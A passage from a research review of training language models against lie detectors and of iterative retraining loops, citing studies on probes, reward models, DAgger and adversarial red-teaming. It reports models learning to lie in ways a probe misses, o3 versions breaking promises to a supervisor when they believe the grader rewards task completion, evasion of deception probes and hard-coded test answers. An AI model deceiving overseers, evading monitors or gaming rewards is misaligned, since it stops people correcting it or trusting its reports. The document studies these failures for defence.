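because every good label that the developer reverses becomes a new error. The detector's flags alone, at 32.4 per cent, satisfy the first condition and fail the second. This may be why deleting all the flagged pairs worked about as well as consulting the arbitrator, even though more than half of the deleted pairs were probably fine. Reversing all of them would have added more errors than it removed.

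Reversing a label is also a weak form of correction. It can only choose between two existing replies, so Song and colleagues had to delete pairs in which both were bad. A labelling model that writes a new reply could give the target model something the data didn't contain, such as an honest report that a spreadsheet would not open. Song and colleagues did not test this, so their result provides little evidence about rewriting the target model's own failures.

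## When does training on a detector's verdicts make a model more honest?

Deleting, penalising or correcting flagged cases deals with the failures a detector catches. The failures it misses can stay in the training data, and a labeller that also misses them may score them above honest answers.

Take the assistant that claims to have compared a spreadsheet it could not open. To a rater who sees only the conversation, "the totals match" looks like a better reply than "the file would not open". Let U be the reward for a false claim that the detector misses, D the reward for one that it flags, and H the reward for an honest reply, with U > H > D. If the detector catches a share t of false claims, a false claim earns on average

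(1 − t)U + tD

which is less than H once t is above (U − H)/(U − D). But this is an average over all the false claims in the data. The detector may catch nearly every claim of one kind and almost none of another, and the second kind earns close to U. The policy with the highest reward is then to make only the false claims that the detector misses. A better detector leaves fewer of them to find, but as long as any remain, they still earn more than honesty.

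The argument holds even if the detector's score isn't part of the reward and only decides which cases get a careful label, because a missed failure receives U either way. The problem arises when unflagged responses are also used for training and their labels come from someone who can be fooled by a plausible lie. A developer can avoid it by training only on flagged cases and their corrections, since missed failures then receive no reward.

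### A lie detector that chooses the labeller

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this incentive with a design close to the full loop. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

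They used 5 per cent of the examples to train a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and kept another 5 per cent for the final test. In the remaining 58,500, the probe sent suspected lies to a costly labeller who recognises them, and everything else to a cheap labeller who prefers a lie to the truth. Both labellers were simulated. A lie earned 2 if the probe missed it and −1 if the probe flagged it, and a truthful response earned 1. The chance that the lie became the preferred response in its pair was

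P(lie preferred) = σ( reward of lie − reward of truth )

For a missed lie this is σ(2 − 1), or 73 per cent, and for a flagged lie it is σ(−1 − 1), or 12 per cent. The paper gives 5 per cent for a flagged lie, which is σ(−3) and matches the gap between a flagged lie and a missed one. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers uses 12 per cent.

With these rewards, a lie picked at random earns 2 − 3t on average, so any detector that catches more than a third of lies makes honesty the better policy for a model that doesn't adapt to it. This is the economic case for the method. Suppose that a tenth of 120,000 responses are lies, and that a probe trained on 300 lies catches 80 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The number of costly labels needed is

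300/0.1 + 120,000 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 18,000

including those spent on finding the 300 lies. Spread at random, 18,000 labels would check 15 per cent of the responses, and the average lie would still earn 1.55, more than the truth. With the probe it would earn −0.4.

Cundy and Gleave then trained models on the labelled pairs, using SFT on the preferred responses followed by DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the trained models' responses were deceptive, and its labels matched human judgements 91 per cent of the time.

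With GRPO, the share of deceptive responses jumped to more than 85 per cent once the probe's true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75 per cent, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of them. With DPO, the share stayed under 25 per cent at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the probe got worse. The table shows three of the models, each tested on 100 prompts. The middle column is the share of training pairs in which the labels should favour the lie, calculated from the 73 and 12 per cent above.

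| Training method and probe's true positive rate | Pairs in which labels favour the lie | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO, 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO, 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, the truthful answer wins most of the comparisons and lies get an average label of only 0.29, yet the model lies almost every time. It can't have learned this from the average label, so it must have learned which lies the detector missed.

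The DPO results look less impressive compared with the original Llama model, which gave deceptive responses to 22 per cent of the prompts before any of this training. DPO mostly kept the model from getting worse, while GRPO with a very good probe made it clearly more honest.

### Exploration and the pull of the starting model

GRPO and DPO used the same labels, so the difference comes from how they use them. GRPO samples eight responses for each prompt. If one is a lie of a kind that the probe tends to miss, the model gets direct feedback that the lie worked. DPO trains on one fixed pair of responses per prompt and samples no new ones. The model can learn that labellers sometimes prefer lies, but has little chance to learn which lies they prefer.

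KL regularisation limits how far training can push a model towards lies that the detector misses. When the probe caught about 68 per cent of lies and the KL penalty weight β was below 0.05, about 90 per cent of the GRPO model's responses were lies that the probe missed. As Cundy and Gleave raised β, the share of deceptive responses fell towards zero. β made much less difference with a probe that caught 91 per cent of lies, and almost none in the DPO runs.

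A high β protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. The reference model here was more or less honest because the SFT stage had not taught it to lie much. In a loop meant to repair the false spreadsheet claim, the reference is usually the model that makes the claim, so a high β would help preserve the claim. Running SFT on corrected cases first and using the resulting model as the reference should reduce this problem.

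A high true positive rate also helps because it leaves the reward model few missed lies to train on, so the reward model doesn't learn to tell them from flagged ones. Cundy and Gleave checked this by training a second reward model on the true reward values, as a stand-in for a more capable one. The target model then needed a better probe to become honest. Some of the protection therefore depends on the reward model failing to learn this distinction, and a stronger reward model could remove it.

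They recommend a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies on the relevant data, off-policy training, strong regularisation towards a trusted honest model, and extra monitoring by something not used in the labelling. Off-policy training fits poorly with a retraining loop, which resamples from the target model every round to match its current failures. DPO on fresh samples explores more than DPO on a fixed dataset, because each round trains the model on its latest responses and their scores. The experiment had only one labelling pass, so it can't show whether DPO's advantage would last over repeated rounds.

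The study also assumed that, apart from chance, labellers' choices depended only on whether a response was a lie and whether the probe had flagged it, but real labellers find some lies harder to spot than others. It used only one dataset. Every pair contained one truthful response and one lie, so the results don't show what happens when labellers also have to weigh how useful a response is.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

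In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used on-policy reinforcement learning and adjusted β so that every model moved about equally far from its reference. With a probe that caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of responses in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest, despite the worry that larger models would be better at finding the lies a probe misses. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

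Fourteen per cent is still high for a probe that misses one lie in a hundred. This may be partly because the final test used a stricter threshold, requiring a score of 0.999 for a flag. The probe might have flagged some of these lies at its training threshold.

With weaker probes, the larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, as feared. But the larger reference models lied less to begin with. In a regression, the reference model's rate of undetected lies generally predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference did. This supports the earlier point that regularisation (β) passes on the reference model's existing behaviour.

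Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version without the costly labeller, in which every flagged response gets the low reward, whether or not it is a lie. At true positive rates of 90 per cent or more, both versions left roughly 10 to 20 per cent undetected deception. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test of the same idea, deception rose again at the highest true positive rates, where the probe also flagged many truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger study found no such rise, even with a probe that wrongly flagged up to half of the truthful responses. But it did not measure whether the models lost other abilities, and a model given low rewards for thousands of good answers might well lose some.

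The probe was less reliable on data that differed from its training data. A probe trained on other models' responses flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses at high true positive rates. Training the probe on that model's own responses largely fixed this. For Qwen models, a probe trained on a different dataset of lies had a false positive rate above 30 per cent when it caught 90 per cent of lies. A developer who uses a ready-made lie detector in a training loop could therefore meet the recommended true positive rate and still send the labelling model many honest answers.

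### Putting the detector in the reward

In these studies the probe affected the target model only through the labels. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a deception probe directly in reinforcement learning, on coding problems that a model can pass by hard-coding the expected test answers. A model trained this way may solve the problems honestly, cheat and get caught, or cheat without setting off the probe. The third outcome occurred, but enough KL regularisation or a heavy enough penalty prevented it, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. However, the largest penalties in Wong and colleagues' screening experiments made many runs collapse into wrong answers.

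Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report a more encouraging case. They trained Gemma-3-12B to fix its own factual errors. One set of probes finds claims that the model has probably made up. The model then chooses to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second set of probes scores the retraction or correction. During training, the second set reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. These probes never read the activations of the model being trained, so it can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

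The complete system made 58 per cent fewer factual errors than the original model. Most of this reduction came from finding and fixing errors while the model was writing, using the best of 32 attempted fixes each time. Without probes or fixes, the trained model made 10 per cent fewer errors than the original. It made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

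Writing better corrections seems to have been easier for the target model than fooling the probes. Prasad and colleagues say this could change with training beyond the 360 steps they used. Their evaluation also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied the probes' labels. They checked its judgements by hand, but a kind of error that Gemini misses could have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

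### How much honesty has to earn

Detector accuracy affects what a lie earns. An honest attempt can fail too, and then it may earn nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the extreme case in which nothing ever catches the lie. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. The answer "correct" always pays b, with no check. The answer "buggy" must come with an input that makes the program fail, and pays r if a test confirms it. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, then on a buggy program honesty pays better than bluffing when

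pr > b

One of the two code models found a valid input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b.

They tested the rule in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code, and school mathematics problems that the model could decline to answer. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Most runs below 1 collapsed into bluffing, but some that were just below it recovered, because training made the model better at the task and so raised p. On one set of puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs became mostly honest again. In four control runs, honest attempts earned the same average reward at the start, but the reward was given at random, whether or not they were right, and all four runs collapsed. A check that rewards only correct work gives the model a reason to improve at the task, which can be enough to restore honesty.

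The simple rule leaves out programs that really are correct. On those, training teaches the model to answer "correct", and the lesson spills over to buggy programs. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on the buggy programs that still get both answers, and κ measures the spillover. On code, 1 + κ started at about 2. Runs with pr/b at 1.25 therefore fell almost to zero honesty and were still climbing back when training ended.

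Raising the reward further caused the opposite mistake. With pr/b at 3, the two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training. Similarly, if the spreadsheet assistant is rewarded much more for admitting that a file would not open than for any other reply, it may start to say this about files that do open.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for honest work at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, three runs on this schedule stayed at least 67 per cent honest. Three runs that had the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest and ended at between 20 and 47 per cent. In a retraining loop, this would mean starting with cases on which the target model can often succeed honestly.

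### Models that side with the grader

A model can also be honest in training because it has learned what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because when the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a model that does what its developers intend.

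To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish.

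They ran this on saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the higher rate. Believing that the grader values honesty made it look very honest, even though its documents also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

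The researchers repeated the exercise with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader over users, developers and a fictional EU law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the others. It also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. A separate test gave a similar result. Switching the grader's supposed preference moved one style choice by an average of 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 points in the ordinary model.

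Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that reward-seeking weakens alignment training. Correcting the spreadsheet claim might teach a reward-seeking model that graders now check for honesty about failed tools, but change little about how it acts where it expects no check. They cite preliminary support from an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues, in which safety training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

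### Keeping one detector out of training

If a model may have learned to pass its detector, developers can no longer use that detector to tell whether the model is honest. They need another detector that was not used in training.

Suppose a developer tries 20 training recipes, of which 4 produce an honest model, and has a detector that passes 90 per cent of honest models and 20 per cent of dishonest ones. If the detector is used only as a final test, it passes 3.6 honest models and 3.2 dishonest ones on average, so a model that passes has a 53 per cent chance of being honest. Suppose instead that the developer trains every model against the detector, and the dishonest ones learn to pass without becoming honest. A pass is then no evidence of honesty, and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the share of recipes that produced an honest model in the first place. This is the worst case. Training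 against a good detector can also make models honest, as it did in several of the experiments above, but the detector's verdicts would look equally good either way.

A developer who holds a detector back can't train on the failures it catches. This loss is easiest to accept when the developer has several detectors that use different inputs. For the spreadsheet claim, a judge model could supply the training flags while a probe is held back, or the reverse.

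A detector can go out of date even if it is never used in training. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and kept it out of the reward. In ten models that ended up bluffing, the probe still ranked true and false cases correctly in 92 to 99 per cent of comparisons. But most of the scores for the puzzles on which the models bluffed had moved past the old threshold, so the probe misjudged 55 to 98 per cent of those puzzles. Because the ranking had held up, a new threshold would have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Setting one requires some freshly labelled cases from the retrained model, and people or a trusted program should check the labels.

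Retraining until a model passes the held-out detector also makes a pass less informative. If each dishonest model has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A developer whose model fails should go back to an earlier version, change the recipe for a stated reason, and count the attempts. Adding the held-out detector's flags to the next round's training data would make it another training detector.

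Reward-seeking models are a harder problem, because they may behave well on anything that looks like a test. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognised that they were being tested for reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought was expected. It therefore makes sense to run the held-out detector on ordinary work as well, where the model has less reason to expect a grade.

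Nobody has tested held-out lie detectors very hard yet. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates detectors on models that were prompted or fine-tuned to lie, but leaves training models directly against the detectors as an important next step.

Developers have also accidentally trained on signals they meant to keep separate. Many monitor a model's written reasoning and try not to train on it. Anthropic has trained on it by accident more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. After a similar accident, OpenAI found no easily measured effect on rewards, and its score for how well the reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers this moderately strong evidence against serious harm, but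 notes that OpenAI repeated the training without the mistake only for GPT-5.4 Instant, not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A loop that passes data between several models every round gives developers many chances to make the same mistake, so it needs an automatic check that no held-out score has reached the training data.

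## What changes over repeated rounds of retraining?

A retrained model can get into situations that the old one never reached. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant has learned to say when a file won't open. It now tries to repair such a file, recovers half the rows, and reports their totals as if they covered the whole spreadsheet. The first round's data contain no case like this, because the old model stopped at the error and made up an answer.

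### Learning from situations the learner creates

Robotics researchers encountered the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method that many later systems follow. One of its examples is a program that steers a kart in a racing game. If the program trains only on a good driver's laps, it rarely sees the kart in a bad position. After one bad turn, it faces a view it has never trained on and is likely to make another mistake.

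To put numbers on this, let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If each step can cost at most 1, the learner's extra cost compared with the expert can be as high as

T²ε

because there are T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 25, or half of the task.

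The method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round of its simplest form trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in every situation the learner reached, and the developer adds these records to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole collection. At the end, the developer keeps the learner that did best on validation data, which may not be the last one.

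After enough rounds, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of no more than

uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single learner on the situations from all N rounds, and O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to undo, such as opening the wrong sheet of a workbook. With u = 2 and the same error rate of 1 per cent, the first term is 1 instead of 25. But if a mistake can't be undone, such as overwriting the user's only copy, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

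In the racing game, the program that only copied the human expert did not improve when given more of the expert's laps. A program trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the copying program often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

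DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to the retraining loop. DAgger's expert labels every situation the learner reaches, whereas the stronger model labels only the cases that the detector flags. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which large neural networks don't have. The number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to uT, which is 100 in the example, but most of the language-model experiments below ran for between two and ten rounds. Finally, the guarantee defines success as agreement with the expert, so a learner that copies the expert's mistakes counts as a success.

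The analogy is closest for agents that work over many turns, and weakest for single questions, where one answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two target models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as agents that fix bugs in real software projects. At every turn, a random draw decided whether the target model or the expert, a coding model with 30 billion parameters, would act. The expert took some of the turns because a weak model working alone soon gets into situations from which there is little to learn, and its share shrank over training. The expert also supplied its own action for every turn, including those the target model took, and the target model was trained to reproduce these actions through SFT.

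On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the larger model solved 7.7 per cent before training, 23.4 per cent after SFT on the expert's successful runs, and 29.8 per cent with DAgger. The smaller model's figures were 11.2, 22.9 and 27.3 per cent. Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller model's choices differed from the expert's in situations the model had reached by itself, as it would in use. With SFT, this difference, measured as KL divergence, fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but then rose to about 0.13, so the later training made the model less like the expert in those situations. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

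*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler arrangement, in which the target model starts a task and the expert finishes it. In Li and colleagues' tests, a version of this did better than SFT but worse than switching turn by turn. All of these methods aim at coding skill rather than alignment. Their results support collecting fresh data each round, but none of them tests what happens when a detector decides which data get labelled.

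### How a falling count can mislead

The detector in the earlier worked example flagged 740 of 1,000 failures. Suppose that 800 of those failures are of an easy kind, which it flags 90 per cent of the time, and 200 are of a hard kind, which it flags 10 per cent of the time. That gives the same total, since 720 + 20 = 740. Suppose also that each round of retraining removes 80 per cent of what the detector flags. Each kind then shrinks in every round by the factor

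1 − 0.8 × true positive rate

which is 0.28 for the easy kind and 0.92 for the hard kind. After n rounds, the number of failures left is 800 × 0.28ⁿ + 200 × 0.92ⁿ.

| Rounds completed | Easy failures | Hard failures | All failures | Failures flagged | Overall true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |
| 1 | 224 | 184 | 408 | 220 | 54% |
| 2 | 63 | 169 | 232 | 73 | 32% |
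| 3 | 18 | 156 | 173 | 31 | 18% |

After three rounds, the detector's count of failures has fallen by 96 per cent and the true number by 83 per cent. Hard failures make up 90 per cent of what remains. The detector hasn't changed, but its overall true positive rate has dropped from 74 to 18 per cent because most of the failures it was good at finding are gone. A developer who measured the detector only before the first round would still believe it catches three in four failures. Seven more rounds would leave about 87 hard failures, of which the detector would flag about 9.

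The example assumes that every round draws a pool of the same size with the same mix of prompts, that the detector's rate for each kind of failure stays fixed, that retraining creates no new failures, and that correcting one failure doesn't prevent others. If the 20 hard cases in the first batch taught the target model to avoid all failures of the hard kind, the problem would largely disappear.

Retraining could also turn some easy failures into hard ones, as when an assistant learns to word a false claim more carefully. If this happened to a tenth of the easy failures that retraining appears to remove, there would be about 242 hard failures after one round, more than at the start, while the detector's count would still fall from 740 to about 226.

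### Four rounds of attack and repair

A similar gap between two measures appeared in *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which trained two copies of LLaMA-65B against each other. The adversary wrote prompts meant to draw harmful responses from the target model. One reward model scored each response for safety and another for helpfulness. Prompts whose responses scored low on safety became training data for the next adversary, and responses that scored well on both measures became SFT data for the next target model.

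The target model therefore learned from its own best responses. No stronger model corrected the bad ones, so *MART* tests repeated rounds of searching, scoring and retraining, but not labelling by a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of responses that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the researchers' own set | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
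| Anthropic's harmlessness test | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The adversary's latest prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

The failure rate on newly generated prompts (bottom row) rose in the second round, even though the target model was getting safer on both test sets, because the adversary was improving too. This rate therefore can't measure progress on its own.

The violation rate on the first test set fell by 84.7 per cent according to the reward model, but that model had also chosen the training data. When people rated the responses, the rate fell by just over half, from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent. Compared with people, the reward model flagged more of the original model's responses and fewer of the final model's.

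Ge and colleagues raise the possibility that the target model learned to produce answers that the reward model scores well, even when they are unsafe. But the same gap appears for ChatGPT, which nobody had trained on this reward model's scores. People judged ChatGPT's answers unsafe on 5.7 per cent of the prompts, while the reward model rated them unsafe on 2.9 per cent. A simpler explanation is that the reward model misses subtle failures, and most failures of a fairly safe model are subtle, as we would expect from the example with two kinds of failure.

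Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, came closer to the full loop. They ran the target model on sets of hostile prompts in batches. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged the bad responses, and the stronger GPT-4 wrote principles describing what was wrong with them. The target model then revised its responses under these principles and trained on the revisions. If GPT-3.5-turbo found nothing wrong in a batch, the target model did not train on it. In one early batch, GPT-4 wrote that the assistant should not support illegal actions; by the 78th iteration it was writing principles about checking arithmetic.

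In one run on Anthropic's collection of hostile conversations, only 81 batches led to any retraining. Most retraining happened early, and later the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, found hardly anything to correct. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model was by then well aligned, but the remaining failures could equally have been ones the judge couldn't recognise. The same judge found no bad responses among the revised ones, which has the same two explanations.

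Human ratings give some independent evidence that the improvement is real. On a truthfulness test, people were satisfied with 44 per cent of Vicuna-13B's answers after training, up from 29 per cent before.

### Detectors and prompts that go out of date

In the example, the detector gets worse only because the mix of failures changes. A real detector may also become less accurate on each kind of failure, since retraining produces responses unlike those it learned from. *MART* shows that prompts can become less effective too. Ge and colleagues tested attacks that add strings of odd text to a prompt to get past a model's defences. These attacks worked best of all in the first round, but lost much of their effect after the target model's first round of safety training.

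*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether retraining the reward model every round keeps it accurate. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this study replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current target model, which had 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose the better response in each pair. A new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learned from these choices, and the target model then trained to score well on it.

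In the first round, the small model's scores were unreliable once the target model had changed a lot. When the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, the target model's score from the gold model dropped below zero. Over later rounds, the small model's scores moved closer to the gold model's, because the new training pairs included the kinds of response that had exploited the previous reward model. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth round with every variant of the method the researchers used.

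Pooling the preference pairs from every round to train each reward model worked best. Training on only the latest pairs or on a mixed sample of fixed size worked less well. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far was no better than using the newest one alone, although with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging came close to pooling by the fourth round.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about the loop. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, so every label was correct by definition and labelling errors could not build up. The KL penalty was also very small (β = 0.0001), which makes it easy for the target model to exploit the reward model.

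The same remedy should work for a detector, provided that its new training data include failures it missed. In the example, the first batch of flags contains 720 easy failures and 20 hard ones, so a detector retrained only on its own flags mostly learns more about the easy kind. The audit of about 1,100 unflagged cases described earlier would add about three missed failures. That is too few to train on, but a model can use them as examples for writing similar prompts.

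### Errors that spread

Repetition can make a failure more common when the target model's own responses become its training data. Suppose that a share e of the responses contain a certain error, and that the filter keeps a share b of those and a share g of all others. In the data that pass the filter, the odds of the error are

e/(1 − e) × b/g

If the target model then makes the error as often as it appears in the training data, each round multiplies the odds of the error by b/g. An error that the filter usually rejects soon disappears, but the same filter can spread a different error. Suppose the judge rates specific detail highly, and keeps 60 per cent of the responses that cite an invented source (b) and 40 per cent of the rest (g). Then b/g is 1.5, and an error that starts in 2 per cent of responses reaches about 6 per cent after three rounds and 54 per cent after ten.

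One defence is to keep sampling from older versions of the model. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, 5,000 example responses and 4,000 human ratings for training a judge. In each round they sampled 200 responses to each of 50,000 new prompts. From the second round on, a third of the responses came from the latest model and the rest from two early versions trained only on the example responses. The judge picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers then trained the original Llama 3 model again on everything collected so far.

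In the made-up example, drawing two-thirds of the responses from fixed versions with a 2 per cent error rate would make the error level off at about 4 per cent instead of spreading. Yasunaga and colleagues report that sampling only from the latest model led to more invented facts and lower scores on some subjects. Their evidence is limited. On science and engineering questions, the scores were 8.26 against 8.32 out of 10, on a test with about ten questions per subject.

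In *ALMA*, the model kept improving for ten rounds, whereas the paper reports that earlier methods usually stopped after about three. The gains got smaller, with the score on the main measure rising from 7.78 to 8.20 in the first five rounds and to 8.34 in the next five. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained on millions of human annotations, scored 8.41. *ALMA* selects good responses and discards the others, as instruction backtranslation does, and it did not study safety in any depth, so its results don't show that ten rounds of retraining on detected failures would also be useful.

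### Skills that fade

A model can also lose abilities that a round's training data leave out. In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta described a version trained only on the best samples from the version before it. That version was worse at writing rhyming lines, even though it had improved overall. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds back to the training data.

A failure-driven loop is especially exposed to this because it is designed to collect an unusual set of cases. On one test, *MART*'s target model was 3 to 4 per cent less helpful after the fourth round than after the first, while its helpfulness on another test was almost unchanged. The researchers added no extra helpfulness data, but they required every training response to reach a minimum helpfulness score.

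In *ITERALIGN*, Vicuna-7B's harmlessness rose steadily while its helpfulness and honesty went up and down. Chen and colleagues attribute this to most of the flagged responses being harmful but otherwise helpful and honest, so the corrections mainly taught harmlessness. The swings may also be due to chance, since the test has only about 60 questions of each kind. Over the whole run, the model gained eight questions on harmlessness, two on honesty and one on helpfulness.

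Developers should therefore include examples from earlier rounds in the ordinary data they mix into each round. They should also test skills unrelated to the failure, including ones they would not normally think to check, such as rhyming when the failure involves harmful requests.

### Starting over or carrying on

The next round of training can begin from the last round's model, from the original model, or from somewhere between the two. Wolf and colleagues compared all three. For the middle option they averaged the models' weights:

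new start = (1 − η) × last round's start + η × last round's final model

The next round starts from the last model when η is 1, and from the last round's starting point when η is 0.

Starting over from the SFT model each round was the most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from a bad one. After exploiting the reward model in the second round, they did not get their average gold score above zero in the third or fourth, even though each new reward model was more accurate. Long training had left their responses with too little variety for further training to improve them. Averaging did better and improved each round, but it could not rescue the worst runs.

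Repeatedly retraining the latest model can keep improving it for a few rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own responses and then trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO, each time continuing from the latest model. After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model to the previous one in 55.5 per cent of comparisons and the previous one in 11.7 per cent, with ties in the rest. After a second round, the figures were 47.7 and 12.5 per cent. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues expect the benefit to level off eventually, but two rounds of DPO are too few to show when.

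Starting over takes more compute, because the model has to train again on all the old data. If each round adds one batch, ten rounds of starting over process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches, while a model that carries on and sees each batch once processes 10. For SFT or DPO on modest datasets, the extra training usually takes little compute compared with collecting the data. *ALMA*, for instance, sampled 200 responses for every one it trained on.

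Starting over discards the old weights but keeps the old data, so if the labelling model misunderstood a rule in the first round, the restarted model will learn the same mistake again. A developer should record which labelling model and which instructions produced each case, so that it can delete or relabel a bad batch later. With such records, starting over is the better default, because the errors from a bad round remain only in the data, where people can inspect them. Continuing to train the same model also keeps the damage in its weights.

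### When to stop

A drop in the number of flags is a poor reason to stop retraining, since the number drops in the same way in the example whether or not the hard failures are going away. *MART* stopped after four rounds, partly because only about 10 per cent of the adversary's prompts still succeeded, which made it hard to collect enough data for another round. Running out of training data is a sound reason to stop using one source of prompts, but it isn't evidence that the model has no failures left. Ge and colleagues suggest turning to other attack methods or to people at that point.

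A better rule relies on a held-out test that people or an unrelated model score after every round. A random sample of ordinary traffic won't do, because the failures are too rare. In the example, the third round cuts failures from 232 to 173 per 100,000 responses. To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart by two standard errors, the developer needs a sample from each model of about

n = 4(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

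or some 47,000 labels per round. If the held-out prompts are ones that provoke the failure 10 per cent of the time, the same improvement takes the rate to about 7.5 per cent, and 1,120 labels per round are enough. The test has to include the hard kind of failure, so its prompts should come from audits, user complaints or human testers, and not from the detector's flags.

The developer can then stop when two rounds in a row bring no measurable gain, and keep the best model so far. Ross and colleagues made keeping the best model part of DAgger, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends it for language models. It describes training a 7-billion-parameter model over four rounds on tasks that included negotiation games. After the first round of training, more than 95 per cent of negotiations in two of the games ended in agreement. This left little room for improvement in later rounds,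 and scores could level off or slip. Choosing the best of several rounds favours a model that was lucky on the test, so the final score should be measured on a second set of prompts not used to choose the model.

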